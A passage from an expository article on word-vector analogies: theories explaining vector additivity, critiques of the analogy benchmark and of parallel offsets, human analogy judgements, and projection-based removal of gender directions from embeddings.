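Their title, *Skip-Gram − Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity*, contains the main condition, which is that all words are equally common. A short calculation shows where it comes in. If x and y occur independently of each other around a neighbour c, Bayes' rule gives

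P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c | x) P(c | y) / P(c)

Under the softmax, adding the vectors of x and y multiplies P(c | x) by P(c | y) but doesn't divide by P(c). The missing division makes no difference if P(c) is the same for every word, but in real text P(c) varies enormously because a few words make up much of any text (Zipf's law). Allen and Hospedales add that negative sampling doesn't learn the softmax probabilities the argument depends on, and that Gittens and his colleagues set the probability of more than two words occurring together to zero.

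Kawin Ethayarajh, David Duvenaud and Graeme Hirst explained word analogies geometrically in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2019). They linked the length of the offset between two words to a variant of PMI called co-occurrence shifted PMI. If this value is the same for king and queen as for man and woman, then two opposite sides of the four-sided figure formed by the words are equally long. A similar condition on king and man and on queen and woman makes the other two sides equal.

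The four words must also lie in one plane, because equal sides alone don't guarantee a parallelogram. A paper parallelogram folded along a diagonal keeps its side lengths but is no longer a parallelogram. Allen and Hospedales objected to the original proof on these grounds, and Fournier and Dunbar think the condition is unlikely to hold in real vectors, where offsets for the same relation tend to be closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

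Allen and Hospedales themselves returned to paraphrase, but began with PMI, which already takes the frequency of the neighbour into account. Allen (2022) gives the central step in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*. For two words a and b that occur together near c,

PMI({a, b}, c) = PMI(a, c) + PMI(b, c) + Δ

Δ = log[ P(a, b | c) / (P(a | c) P(b | c)) ] − log[ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

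Δ measures how much a and b depend on each other. It is zero if they occur independently, both in the text as a whole and around c.

Now use this formula for {king, woman} and again for {man, queen}. If the two pairs paraphrase each other, with the same neighbours around "king" and "woman" together as around "man" and "queen" together, the left-hand sides are equal. Rearranging gives

PMI(queen, c) = PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) + PMI(woman, c) + paraphrase error + Δ(king, woman) − Δ(man, queen)

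The paraphrase error is log[P(c | man, queen) / P(c | king, woman)]. If the words within each pair depend on each other in similar ways, the Δ terms cancel. Analogies therefore have an advantage over simple sums such as man + royal, whose single Δ term has nothing to cancel it. Allen and Hospedales assume that compressing the rows of the PMI matrix into word vectors roughly preserves addition.

They read the result as a definition of analogy, in which "man is to king" means that adding some context words and removing others makes the neighbours of "man" resemble those of "king". The analogy holds if the same changes also turn "woman" into "queen". When they calculated the errors from the text8 corpus, the total was smaller for "queen" than for the other words they plotted.

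The formula is an identity, so it is true of any four words, even unrelated ones, as long as the probabilities aren't zero. It explains analogies only if the errors are small when an analogy works. Fournier and Dunbar tested this with BATS, a large set of analogies, and found that only 16% of the relevant word pairs, such as "king" and "woman", occurred within the same window of five words in text8. The paraphrase error is undefined for the rest. Allen and Hospedales had asked for a text and a window large enough to avoid zeros, but word2vec still solved analogies at the expected rate when trained on text8 with the same five-word window.

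For each pair that did occur together, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all 100 million pairs of common words by how well they paraphrased it. If paraphrase explained the analogies well, {man, queen} would rank near the top for {king, woman}. The correct pair's average rank was between about 727,000 and 52 million, depending on the category. The dependence errors were usually several times the size of the paraphrase error. Sparse counts may have inflated some of these figures, but it is still hard to see how paraphrase can explain analogies that succeed when the supposed paraphrases are absent from the text or match so poorly.

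### Words as lists of attributes

Like Rumelhart and Abrahamson's animal space, Korchinski and colleagues' model starts from the meanings of words. It represents each word as a list of d attributes, each with the value −1 or 1. One attribute might be male or female, another common or royal, and another singular or plural. Every combination is a word, so d attributes give 2ᵈ words.

Let M(i, j) stand for P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)), so that PMI is log M. The main assumption is that each attribute multiplies M by its own factor, regardless of the other attributes:

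M(i, j) = Πₖ (1 + sₖ aₖ a′ₖ)

Here aₖ and a′ₖ are the values of attribute k for the two words, and sₖ, between 0 and 1, is the attribute's strength. If the words match on an attribute of strength 0.5, its factor is 1.5, and if they differ it is 0.5. (This is the simplest version, in which both values of each attribute are equally common.)

The ratio rule behind GloVe follows from the model. King and queen differ only in gender, so every other factor cancels in P(χ | king)/P(χ | queen), and the ratio depends only on the gender of χ. The ratio P(χ | man)/P(χ | woman) is the same.

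Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Since aₖa′ₖ is always 1 or −1, each term has only two possible values, log(1 + sₖ) and log(1 − sₖ), and a constant plus a multiple of aₖa′ₖ can reproduce both:

log(1 + sₖ aₖ a′ₖ) = δₖ + γₖ aₖ a′ₖ

with δₖ = ½ log(1 − sₖ²) and γₖ = ½ log[(1 + sₖ)/(1 − sₖ)]. If one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, the formula gains a term ηₖ(aₖ + a′ₖ). Altogether,

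log M(i, j) = Σₖ [ δₖ + ηₖ(aₖ + a′ₖ) + γₖ aₖ a′ₖ ]

In each row of this table, word i is fixed and only the attributes a′ₖ of word j vary. Each entry is a constant plus a multiple of each a′ₖ, so every row is a weighted sum of the same d + 1 lists, which are a list of ones and one list for each attribute. A table's rank is the number of independent lists needed to build its rows, so log M has rank at most d + 1. With eight attributes, there are 256 words and 65,536 entries, but nine lists are enough to build the whole table.

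Factorising log M therefore gives word vectors whose entries are constants plus fixed multiples of the attributes. If the attribute lists satisfy king − man + woman = queen, the word vectors satisfy it exactly too, whatever the strengths.

### King and queen with two attributes

A small example shows why the logarithm matters. Let g be −1 for male and 1 for female, with strength 0.5, and let r be −1 for common and 1 for royal, with strength 0.2. Then

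M = (1 + 0.5gg′)(1 + 0.2rr′)

The entries of M for words occurring near "queen" are 1.8 for queen itself, 1.2 for woman, 0.6 for king and 0.4 for man. The ratios 1.8/1.2 and 0.6/0.4 are both 1.5, but the differences 1.8 − 1.2 and 0.6 − 0.4 are 0.6 and 0.2. Vector arithmetic uses differences, and taking logarithms turns equal ratios into equal differences.

The logarithm of M is approximately

log M ≈ −0.16 + 0.55gg′ + 0.20rr′

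Leaving out the constant, which is the same for every pair, each word gets the vector (√0.55 g, √0.20 r), so that the dot products reproduce the remaining terms. Multiplying out M itself gives a fourth term:

M = 1 + 0.5gg′ + 0.2rr′ + 0.1(gr)(g′r′)

The last term requires a coordinate for the product gr, so each word's vector becomes (1, √0.5 g, √0.2 r, √0.1 gr).

| | vector from log M | vector from M |
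|---|---|---|
| man | (−0.74, −0.45) | (1, −0.71, −0.45, 0.32) |
| woman | (0.74, −0.45) | (1, 0.71, −0.45, −0.32) |
| king | (−0.74, 0.45) | (1, −0.71, 0.45, −0.32) |
| queen | (0.74, 0.45) | (1, 0.71, 0.45, 0.32) |
| king − man + woman | (0.74, 0.45) | (1, 0.71, 0.45, −0.95) |

With log M, the sum is exactly queen. With M, the first three coordinates are right, but the last is −0.95 instead of 0.32. This puts the sum about 1.26 from queen and 1.10 from woman, so the nearest word is woman. The error comes from the product gr, which isn't additive. It is 1 for man and queen and −1 for king and woman, so king − man + woman gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, while queen has 1.

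The error matters here only because "woman" counts as a possible answer. Google's scoring program would exclude the three words in the question, leaving only "queen" in this tiny vocabulary. Korchinski and colleagues included the question words, so their scoring was stricter.

Shortening the vectors from M can also help. The product has the smallest weight, 0.1, so a program that keeps only the three strongest coordinates drops it and gets queen exactly right. This doesn't always work. With strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the product of the two strong attributes has a weight of 0.72 and ranks above the weak attribute, so vectors long enough to include the weak attribute also include the unwanted product. Log M has no products, so in the model its accuracy reaches 100% once the vectors have d numbers, and longer vectors don't lower it.

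### Wikipedia, noise and missing pairs

Korchinski and colleagues compared the two tables on Wikipedia text, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and Mikolov and colleagues' analogy questions. Because many pairs of words never occur together and the logarithm of 0 is undefined, they added 0.01 to each entry of M before taking logarithms. Accuracy rose with the number of dimensions for both tables, but log M did better than M, and its accuracy levelled off at high dimensions. This agrees with the model, although any explanation based on PMI would also predict this advantage for log M.

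Real counts are noisy, so they multiplied each entry in the model's table by a random factor. Even when the factors were typically as large as two or three, or as small as a half or a third, vectors from log M still gave excellent accuracy on analogies. This is because each attribute affects every row and column of the table, while independent errors don't add up to a consistent pattern. Vectors with very many dimensions did worse, because the dimensions left over after capturing the real attributes begin to fit the noise.

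The assumption that every combination of attributes forms a word is clearly false, so Korchinski and colleagues also removed words at random. With 12 attributes there are 4,096 possible words. Keeping 15% of them leaves about 600 words and less than 3% of the entries in the original table. The analogies still worked, even with noise added, as long as the vectors had at least 12 numbers.

The offset from king to queen does not seem to depend much on sentences that mention both words. In 2020, Hsiao-Yu Chiang, Jose Camacho-Collados and Zachary Pardos found that analogies persist even when the training text omits sentences containing such pairs. Korchinski and colleagues did something similar with the Wikipedia table in perhaps their most informative test. For one relation at a time, they set the co-occurrences of all its pairs to zero, and accuracy barely dropped.

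Their model explains why the gender pattern survives when pairs of words that differ only in gender are removed. In a co-occurrence table of 256 words, each word has one such partner, so removing the pairs changes only 256 of the 65,536 entries. The gender of "queen" still affects how often it occurs with every other male or female word. As the vocabulary grows, the gender pattern strengthens in proportion to the number of words, while the disturbance from the missing pairs grows no faster than the square root of that number.

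This result is evidence against any explanation in which an analogy depends on particular words occurring together. It fits the ratio rule well, since the ratio involves the whole vocabulary.

### Which attributes come first

A factorisation picks out the strongest patterns in the table, called its eigenvectors, and each additional number in the word vectors lets them include one more. Dhruva Karkada and colleagues studied these eigenvectors in *Solvable Dynamics of Self-Supervised Word Embeddings and the Emergence of Analogical Reasoning* (2025). According to Korchinski and colleagues, that study found that the strongest eigenvectors of M already separate different aspects of meaning, and that analogies at first become more accurate as the vectors include more eigenvectors.

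Training can pick up the patterns in the same order. Suppose a single coordinate a has to grow until a² equals the strength λ of its pattern, and that training reduces the squared error (λ − a²)² in small steps. Up to a constant, a then changes at the rate

da/dt = a(λ − a²)

While a is close to 0, it grows roughly like e^(λt), so stronger patterns grow faster. Starting from a = 0.01, a² reaches half its final value at about t = 8.5 for gender, with a strength of 0.5, and at about t = 19 for royalty, with a strength of 0.2. For part of the time in between, king and queen have different vectors but king and man have nearly the same one, so analogies about royalty can't work yet.

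However, this order depends on the training method. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) includes a case where weighting the squared error differently makes a model learn all the patterns at the same time. The calculation above also treats each pattern separately and starts from very small values.

### What real text leaves unexplained

Korchinski and colleagues call their model a great simplification. A word with several meanings, such as "bank", doesn't fit a single list of attributes. Some attributes also depend on others. For example, asking what kind of mammal something is makes sense for a dog but not for a chair. The researchers showed that the main structure remains if attributes can be neutral, so that "chair" needn't be male or female, but they left hierarchies of attributes for later work.

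They also don't identify the attributes of real words. The model is defined with attributes such as gender, but to find them in Wikipedia someone has to factorise the table and interpret the resulting patterns. Without knowing what the attributes are, it is just as hard to check the assumption that they act independently. For example, English words for female royalty ("queen", "princess") may have different neighbours from words for female actors or waiters, in which case gender wouldn't multiply the counts by the same factor each time.

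Real word vectors depart from the exact theory. If they were exactly constants plus multiples of independent attributes, a fixed weighted sum of a vector's entries, plus a constant, could equal 1 for every word with an attribute and 0 for every word without it. Quigley (2026), in *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, tested pretrained GloVe and word2vec vectors on yes-or-no properties of things and found none for which this worked. For most properties, a weighted sum could still separate the two groups perfectly, but only with a cut-off, because words in the same group got different values.

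The size of the departure seems to depend on the properties. When Quigley trained vectors to allow exact readings while staying close to the originals, the new vectors kept 98–99% of the original variation for one set of everyday features, but only 80–83% for properties from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

None of the theories explains well why some relations, such as comparatives, work much better than others, such as currencies. Fournier and Dunbar noticed that Allen and Hospedales's error terms were fairly similar across categories even though success rates differed greatly. In the attribute model, weak attributes need longer vectors and are more affected by noise. This could explain some of the variation, but testing it would require measuring the strength of each attribute in real text before running the analogies.

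## What the analogy test measures

The analogy program is not allowed to answer "king", "man" or "woman", so the answer "queen" does not by itself show that the offset from man to woman led there. Linzen (2016) removed this restriction in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*. With skip-gram vectors and Google's questions, the word nearest to b − a + a* (king − man + woman in this example) was b itself ("king") in 93% of cases and a* ("woman") in another 5%.

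In the best-known example, man : woman :: king : ?, "king" would probably also score higher than "queen". "Queen" scores 0.80 in Church's figures. The score for "king" is 1 − cos(king, man) + cos(king, woman), so it is lower than 0.80 only if "king" is more similar to "man" than to "woman" by more than 0.20. For the plural "kings", that difference is 0.12.

Linzen notes that a person solving the analogy would also rule out the words in the question, so the restriction isn't unreasonable. But it makes a correct answer weaker evidence about the offset, because the program may simply have returned the nearest word it was allowed to give.

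### Answering without the offset

To find out how much the offset contributes, Linzen tried rules that ignore part of the question or reverse the offset. One returns the word nearest to b and ignores a and a*. Another returns the word nearest to b + a* and ignores a. A third subtracts the offset instead of adding it, and returns the word nearest to b − (a* − a). All of them still exclude the question words as possible answers.

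On plurals, such as banana : bananas, returning the word nearest to b gave the correct answer 70% of the time, and moving from b in the wrong direction still gave it 45% of the time. A singular noun and its plural occur near much the same words, so the plural is often the closest available word whichever way the offset points.

The full sum beat these rules in every category, so the offset does help. How much it helps depends on the vectors. Linzen compared three sets that differed in how many neighbouring words the training used:

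| neighbours on each side | full sum | nearest to b + a* | nearest to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 | 58% | 32% | 25% |

With five neighbours, a rule that ignores *a* gets about half the score of the full sum. The full sum's score is lowest with two neighbours, but a much larger share of it depends on the offset. Ranking the three sets by test score would therefore put the set with the best evidence for consistent offsets last.

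Linzen also reversed the questions. If a* − a equals b* − b, then a − a* equals b − b*, so the arithmetic should work equally well backwards. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. For American cities and states it fell from 69% to 17%, probably because a state has many cities and the test accepts only one. For example, Illinois : Chicago :: California : ? has several reasonable answers.

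That doesn't explain the drop from 90% to 53% on well-known capitals, because each country in the list has just one capital. Here the words' nearest neighbors probably matter. A country may be the closest word to its capital even though other countries are closer to that country than the capital is. Across categories, the change in accuracy after reversal correlated at 0.72 with the change for the rule that uses only b.

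### Forty relations instead of fourteen

Google's questions also cover a narrow range of relations. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a broader test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, which combine into about 99,000 questions. Ten relations concern inflection (follow : followed), ten derivation (create : recreate), ten word meanings such as synonyms and opposites (sofa : couch), and ten facts about the world (fox : den). Where several answers are reasonable, the test accepts any listed answer.

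GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on Google's questions scored 28.5% on BATS. Accuracy varied widely between relations. With vectors made from neighbour counts, it was 77% on capitals and 71% on regular plurals, but 25% on male and female words (the relation behind king and queen), 16% on exact synonyms, 2% on young animals (cat : kitten) and 0% on pairs like life : lifeless. A typical mistake was to complete cherry : red :: potato : ? with "potatoes", as one would expect from a method that mostly searches near b, here "potato".

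Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, ran BATS on the word2vec vectors that Google had trained on news, with and without the exclusion of the question words:

| | question words excluded | question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| inflection | 68.6% | 9.9% |
| derivation | 15.8% | 0.5% |
| facts about the world | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| word meanings | 6.3% | 0.6% |

The third row hardly changes, likely because excluding the question's words from the possible answers rules out some correct answers while preventing wrong answers to other questions (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017, *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*). For example, the right answer to snow : white :: sugar : ? is "white", which the standard test excludes because it is already in the question.

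Rogers and her colleagues used BATS to ask why some relations are so much easier than others. They found mainly that accuracy fell steadily as b and b* became less similar, and Levy and Goldberg's product rule showed the same trend. This explains much of the gap between inflection and derivation. "Follow" and "followed" have similar neighbours, whereas "happy" and "happiness" are different parts of speech and appear in different places in a sentence. No set of vectors could put all related words close together, because every word takes part in many relations. On this view, the score depends heavily on which relations the test's makers chose.

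The choice of example pair also affects the result. Rogers and colleagues kept marry : remarry as the pair to complete and tried ten different examples of the prefix "re-". Only apply : reapply gave "remarry". Acquire : reacquire gave "fiancée", engage : reengage gave "eloped", and most of the others gave "marries" or "marrying". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same each time, so the offsets must differ, even for a prefix with such a regular meaning. The margins were small, though. With engage : reengage, "eloped" had a cosine of 0.52 with the sum, and "remarry" had 0.51.

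### How parallel the offsets have to be

A little algebra shows what the test requires. Let all word vectors have length 1, and write oₐ for the offset a* − a and o_b for b* − b. Leaving out the length of the sum, as before, the score of the right answer is

(b + oₐ) · b* = b · b* + b · oₐ + oₐ · o_b

The first term is the similarity between the two words in the pair. The second doesn't involve b*. Only the third compares the two offsets, as the test was meant to do. When Fournier and colleagues measured the terms on BATS, the first was by far the largest.

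Now suppose the program may answer b. The right answer wins only if its score is higher than that of b:

(b + oₐ) · (b* − b) > 0

Since b* − b is o_b, and b · o_b equals b · b* − 1, this becomes

oₐ · o_b > 1 − b · b*

The right-hand side is half the squared length of o_b, because |b* − b|² = 2 − 2(b · b*). So if the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must be above 0.5, which means an angle under 60°, however near or far apart the words are.

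Real offsets are rarely that parallel. In the news vectors, the average cosine between two offsets of the same relation was 0.30 for inflection, 0.16 for derivation, 0.20 for facts about the world and 0.03 for word meanings. This explains why Linzen's program kept returning b. Fournier and his colleagues found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves, so adding one moves the sum a long way from b. But the sum tends to move towards a region with no words in it, so b remains the nearest word. Their finding contradicts an earlier suggestion by Rogers and her colleagues that the offset is too small to move the sum away from b.

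### Relations that no offset can represent

For some relations the problem is not a matter of degree. Suppose one offset r leads from the first word to the second in every pair, so that b* = b + r. For opposites this requires

hot + r = cold and cold + r = hot

If adding the same vector r to any word's vector gave the vector of its antonym, adding r to "hot" would give "cold", and adding it again would give "hot", so 2r = 0. Then r would be zero, and "hot" and "cold" would have the same vector. The same holds for any other symmetric relation, such as synonymy. The relation from male to female words avoids this problem because it only goes one way.

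Scoring by cosine doesn't help. If the sums only have to point in the right direction, then hot + r = λ cold and cold + r = μ hot for some positive numbers λ and μ. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (1 + μ) hot = (1 + λ) cold, so the two vectors still point in the same direction.

Relations that map many words to one have a similar problem. If Chicago + r = Illinois and Springfield + r = Illinois, then Chicago and Springfield must share a vector. Conversely, Illinois − r would have to equal the vectors for both cities. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues, 2020) points out that this affects every BATS question with several correct answers, such as Darwin's occupation, for which the test accepts naturalist, biologist and geologist.

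A single offset r can't represent nested categories either. A spaniel is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal, so the offset from "spaniel" to "animal" should be 2r. But a spaniel is also a kind of animal, so the offset should be r. Then 2r = r, and r is zero again. Rumelhart and Abrahamson had this kind of trouble with the word "animal". For days of the week, seven steps lead from Monday back to Monday, so 7r = 0 and r is zero here too.

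All this rules out an exact offset, but the test only needs the right word to be the nearest one allowed. Opposites such as up : down were the easiest of the ten relations between word meanings in BATS, with 33% correct for the count vectors. The order of the pairs may be part of the reason. If a list always puts the positive word first, as in clean : dirty, r can stand for "the negative one", which is not its own inverse. More probably, opposites do well because they occur near the same words, so each is among the other's closest neighbours.

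### Regular offsets that the test misses

A bad test could fail to reveal a real regularity. Fournier and colleagues complained that critics had not made clear whether they doubted the test or the regularity itself, and set out to measure offsets directly.

Offsets can resemble each other even if they don't capture which words belong together. Natalie Schluter's *The Word Analogy Testing Caveat* (2018) raised the possibility that training sorts words into classes, with countries in one region and capitals in another. Every offset from a country to a capital would then point in roughly the same direction, including the one from France to Beijing. That direction would separate capitals from countries without matching any capital to its country.

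To tell these cases apart, Fournier and his colleagues shuffled the second words within each relation, so that France might be paired with Beijing and China with Ottawa. Their pairing consistency score is the chance that a randomly chosen cosine between two true offsets is higher than one between two shuffled offsets. A score of 0.5 means that the correct pairing makes no difference, and 1 means that every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one.

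| | mean cosine, true pairs | mean cosine, shuffled pairs | pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| derivation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| facts about the world | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| word meanings | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

For inflection, true offsets are clearly more parallel than shuffled ones, and derivation shows a weaker version of the same thing. So the regularity is real, and for derivation the standard test badly understates it. For facts about the world, most of the similarity survives shuffling, as Schluter's argument would predict. (Each row averages ten relations, so capitals may do better than their row suggests.)

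The new score also changes which vectors look best. Numberbatch, a set of vectors built from text and outside knowledge about word meanings, had the highest pairing consistency on all four types. But on the standard test it scored 36% on inflection and 6% on facts about the world, while word2vec scored 69% and 20%.

Kennedy and her colleagues found that offsets were even less parallel in the 19 sets of vectors they examined. The average cosine within a relation was between 0.05 and 0.11, so a typical pair of offsets was almost at right angles. Yet they could still find a useful direction for each relation. They fitted a flat boundary between the first words and the second words of the known pairs, with as wide a margin as possible on either side. The direction at right angles to that boundary separates the two groups most cleanly. Adding a vector in this direction to a new word's vector gives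 the starting point for the search.

On the news vectors this had an F1 score of 0.51, compared with 0.35 for adding the average offset and 0.20 for searching around b. F1 combines how many of the correct answers a method finds with how highly it ranks them. The program could return words from the question. The new point was often farther from the right answer than b was, but it did better because it had a higher cosine with the right answer and a lower one with the words around b.

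It may seem strange that one vector can serve for 50 offsets that are nearly at right angles to one another. Suppose that each offset is a shared part r plus a part e of its own, and that the individual parts have nothing in common:

oᵢ = r + eᵢ

The cosine between two such offsets is |r|² / (|r|² + |e|²), where r is the part they share and e is the part specific to each pair. If the cosine is 0.1, the shared part makes up only 10% of an offset's squared length, so an analogy from a single pair mostly reflects what is specific to that pair. Averaging 50 offsets keeps r and divides the squared length of the pair-specific part by 50, which raises the shared part to about 85% of the average's squared length.

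Mikolov and colleagues' gain from averaging ten pairs is consistent with this. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, also got better results by averaging. They gained up to 30% more, for some vectors and relations, by estimating whether a candidate belongs to the right class of words. For king and queen, this method looks for the word closest to "king" among words that resemble "woman", "sister" and "wife". It requires a coherent class of words rather than an offset, and the synonyms of arbitrary words don't form such a class.

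Subtraction is still useful when there are no examples to learn from. In *Compositional Approaches for Representing Relations Between Words*, Hakami and Bollegala (2017) compared four ways of representing the relation between two words by combining their vectors: subtraction, addition, entry-by-entry multiplication, and concatenation. Subtraction worked best on sets of word analogies.

### What people answer and what they prefer

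Word vectors also let researchers test Rumelhart and Abrahamson's theory of human analogies on a much wider range of words than the original 30 mammals. In *Parallelograms revisited*, Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) collected about 30 human answers to each of over 800 incomplete analogies. They used three rules to rank all the words in a large vocabulary, and checked how highly each rule ranked people's answers. The first rule is the parallelogram. The second is Linzen's simplest baseline, which ranks words by their similarity to b. The third ranks words by their closeness to b if a is closer to a* than to b, and by their closeness to a* otherwise.

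The baseline did slightly better than the parallelogram. When the two ranked a response differently, the baseline's rank was better 54% of the time with word2vec vectors and 57% with GloVe. For the most popular answer to each question, the parallelogram did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

People may fall back on similar words because that is easier than working out a relation, so in a second experiment Peterson and colleagues asked participants directly how similar the relations in two word pairs were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The cosine between the two offsets predicted these ratings well for some relations, especially for people and their tools (farmer : tractor). It failed completely for synonyms, for opposites, and for pairs that match a thing with a quality it lacks (harmony : discordant). The algebra above predicts the failure for synonyms and opposites,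 but not for the last group.

Two further experiments tested whether people's ratings of analogies have properties that any distance between fixed points must have. A distance is the same in both directions, but the ratings sometimes depended on which pair people saw first. People rated angry : smile and exhausted : run 4.76 in that order and 2.36 in the reverse order. Perhaps those who saw angry : smile first thought that an angry person doesn't want to smile, and an exhausted person doesn't want to run. Those who saw exhausted : run first may have thought that running causes exhaustion, which doesn't fit the other pair because smiling doesn't cause anger. Of 500 comparisons, 75 differed significantly between the two orders, when chance would produce about 25.

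Distances also obey the triangle inequality, so two points that are both close to a third can't be very far from each other. People thought that nurse : patient was like mother : baby, and that mother : baby was like frog : tadpole, but not that nurse : patient was like frog : tadpole. Mother : baby can mean either caring for someone or being the adult form, and a single offset can't switch between the two. Nine of the twelve sets of pairs that Peterson and his colleagues designed to test this violated the inequality by more than chance would explain.

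People might recognise a good analogy without being able to think of one, in which case their own answers would be a poor guide to what they consider a good answer. To test this, Liu and colleagues also had six language models complete the same analogies, and asked 390 people to rate a selection of the human and model answers. The models produced answers that no participant had thought of. For diary : person :: crown : ?, the best human answer was "king", rated 3.50, while models gave "monarch", rated 4.00.

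Answers from five of the six models got higher average ratings than people's answers, but by no more than 0.18 points on the seven-point scale. The models' lead was larger on questions where their answers fitted the parallelogram better than people's did, as measured with GloVe vectors. Similarity to b did not explain the lead and, if anything, was associated with a smaller one. When Liu and her colleagues compared only the most common answers to each question, the lead disappeared, because much of it had come from the weaker answers a few people gave. In that comparison, a better fit to the parallelogram was still associated with a higher rating.

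This has no bearing on how the models solve analogies. Offsets between the models' own activations predicted the ratings less well than offsets between GloVe vectors did.

The two studies' measurements agree. Liu and her colleagues also found that similarity to b gave a better average rank to the answers people produced. However, the 1% of human answers that the parallelogram ranked worst accounted for half of its average rank. The parallelogram placed more of people's answers near the top of the list than similarity did.

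Peterson and his colleagues concluded that the parallelogram doesn't adequately explain how people form even simple analogies. Liu and her colleagues instead think it describes what makes an analogy good, and that people often fail to produce answers that meet this standard. Their ratings give this idea modest support. Across individual analogies, the cosine between the offsets correlated with the ratings at 0.19, accounting for less than 4% of the variation. Retraining the GloVe vectors to form better parallelograms raised the correlation to 0.22.

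Liu and her colleagues also didn't repeat the experiments on order or the triangle inequality, in which people judged analogies instead of producing them. Those results are harder to explain as a failure to think of the right word. If each word has one fixed vector, the cosine between two offsets is the same in either order, so it can't match both 4.76 and 2.36.

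## Removing a gender direction from word vectors

Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, used offsets to edit the word vectors themselves, rather than to find words as the analogy tests had. He had trained word2vec on about 14 million student reviews of university teachers, and wanted to see what the relations between words would look like without gender. He took the offsets between "he" and "she" and between "man" and "woman", and removed the part of every word's vector that lay along them. "Guy" rose from the 1,826th most similar word to "she" to about the sixth. "Bubbly" and "ditzy" dropped out of the twenty nearest words, and "professor" replaced "teacher".

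### Projection and addition

This kind of removal is a projection. Let g be the offset scaled to length 1. The dot product w · g then measures how far a vector w extends along g, and the edit subtracts exactly that much:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

Nothing is left along g, because w′ · g = w · g − (w · g)(g · g) = 0. For example, let g = (0.6, 0.8, 0), with positive values for female, and take three invented word vectors:

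| | w | w · g | w′ after projection | w · g after subtracting 0.7g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.5, 0.5, 0.7) | 0.7 | (0.08, −0.06, 0.7) | 0 |
| teacher | (0.5, −0.25, 0.8) | 0.1 | (0.44, −0.33, 0.8) | −0.6 |
| surgeon | (0.3, −0.6, 0.7) | −0.3 | (0.48, −0.36, 0.7) | −1.0 |

Projection subtracts 0.7g from "nurse" and 0.1g from "teacher", and adds 0.3g to "surgeon", so all three end up at zero along g. Subtracting 0.7g from every word also brings "nurse" to zero, but it is still 1.0 further along g than "surgeon". Adding 0.7g back to every word undoes this shift, but projection can't be undone because words that differed only along g now have the same vector.

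### Pairs like "she" and "he"

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, turned projection into a method for removing gender stereotypes. They first looked for stereotypes in the vectors that Google had trained on news. Instead of completing an analogy from three words, their program started with only "she" and "he" and scored every possible pair of words x and y:

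S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The distance limit keeps the two words related. Without it, the best partner for almost any word on the "he" side was "her". Matching the offset's length as well as its direction also worked poorly, producing pairs such as petite–diminutive and seventh inning–eighth inning.

Ten American crowd workers judged each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs. At least half the workers considered 72 pairs appropriate, such as queen–king and convent–monastery, and 29 stereotyped, such as sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon.

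The analogy in the paper's title came from the ordinary sum rule, which can't return a word from the question. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, lifted that restriction and repeated some well-known examples on the same vectors:

| | question words excluded | question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : doctor :: she : ? | nurse | doctor |
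| man : computer programmer :: woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

So the program answered "nurse" when it was not allowed to answer "doctor". But the answers in the last column don't show that the vectors are free of bias, because without the restriction the program usually returns one of the words in the question. Nissim and colleagues object to using analogies as evidence of human biases in word vectors, but they don't dispute that the vectors contain them.

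The pair score has the same restriction built in, since a word paired with itself has no offset and scores 0. Its answers also depend on the distance limit and the vocabulary size. For man : doctor :: woman : ?, a limit of 0.8 gives "doctors", 0.9 gives "nurse", 1.0 gives "midwife" and 1.2 gives "woman". Bolukbasi and colleagues used a limit of 1.0 and only the 50,000 most common words. With a larger vocabulary, the answer is "gynecologist", which ranks 51,839th.

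People's expectations affect the results too. In the first version of a 2019 paper, Thomas Manzini and his colleagues accidentally entered their questions about race the wrong way round and still found answers that looked biased. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the paper's third version, one of the reported answers ranked 7,172nd on average.

### Neutralising and equalising

To edit the vectors, Bolukbasi and colleagues needed a better estimate of the gender direction than one pair could give. "Man", for instance, is also a verb and an exclamation. They used ten pairs, including she–he, mother–father and Mary–John, and took the first principal component of the offsets oᵢ. This is the unit vector g that maximises

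Σᵢ (g · oᵢ)²

Because of the squares, the order of the words in a pair doesn't matter, though it would in an average. This one direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten offsets.

They then edited the vectors in two ways:

1. **Neutralise.** Project g out of every word that isn't gendered by definition, and scale the result back to length 1. To decide which words to leave alone, they picked 218 gendered words with the help of dictionary definitions, and trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449.
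2. **Equalise.** For a pair such as grandmother and grandfather, average the two vectors and project g out of the average to get ν. The new vectors are ν + sg and ν − sg, where s = √(1 − |ν|²) gives both a length of 1.

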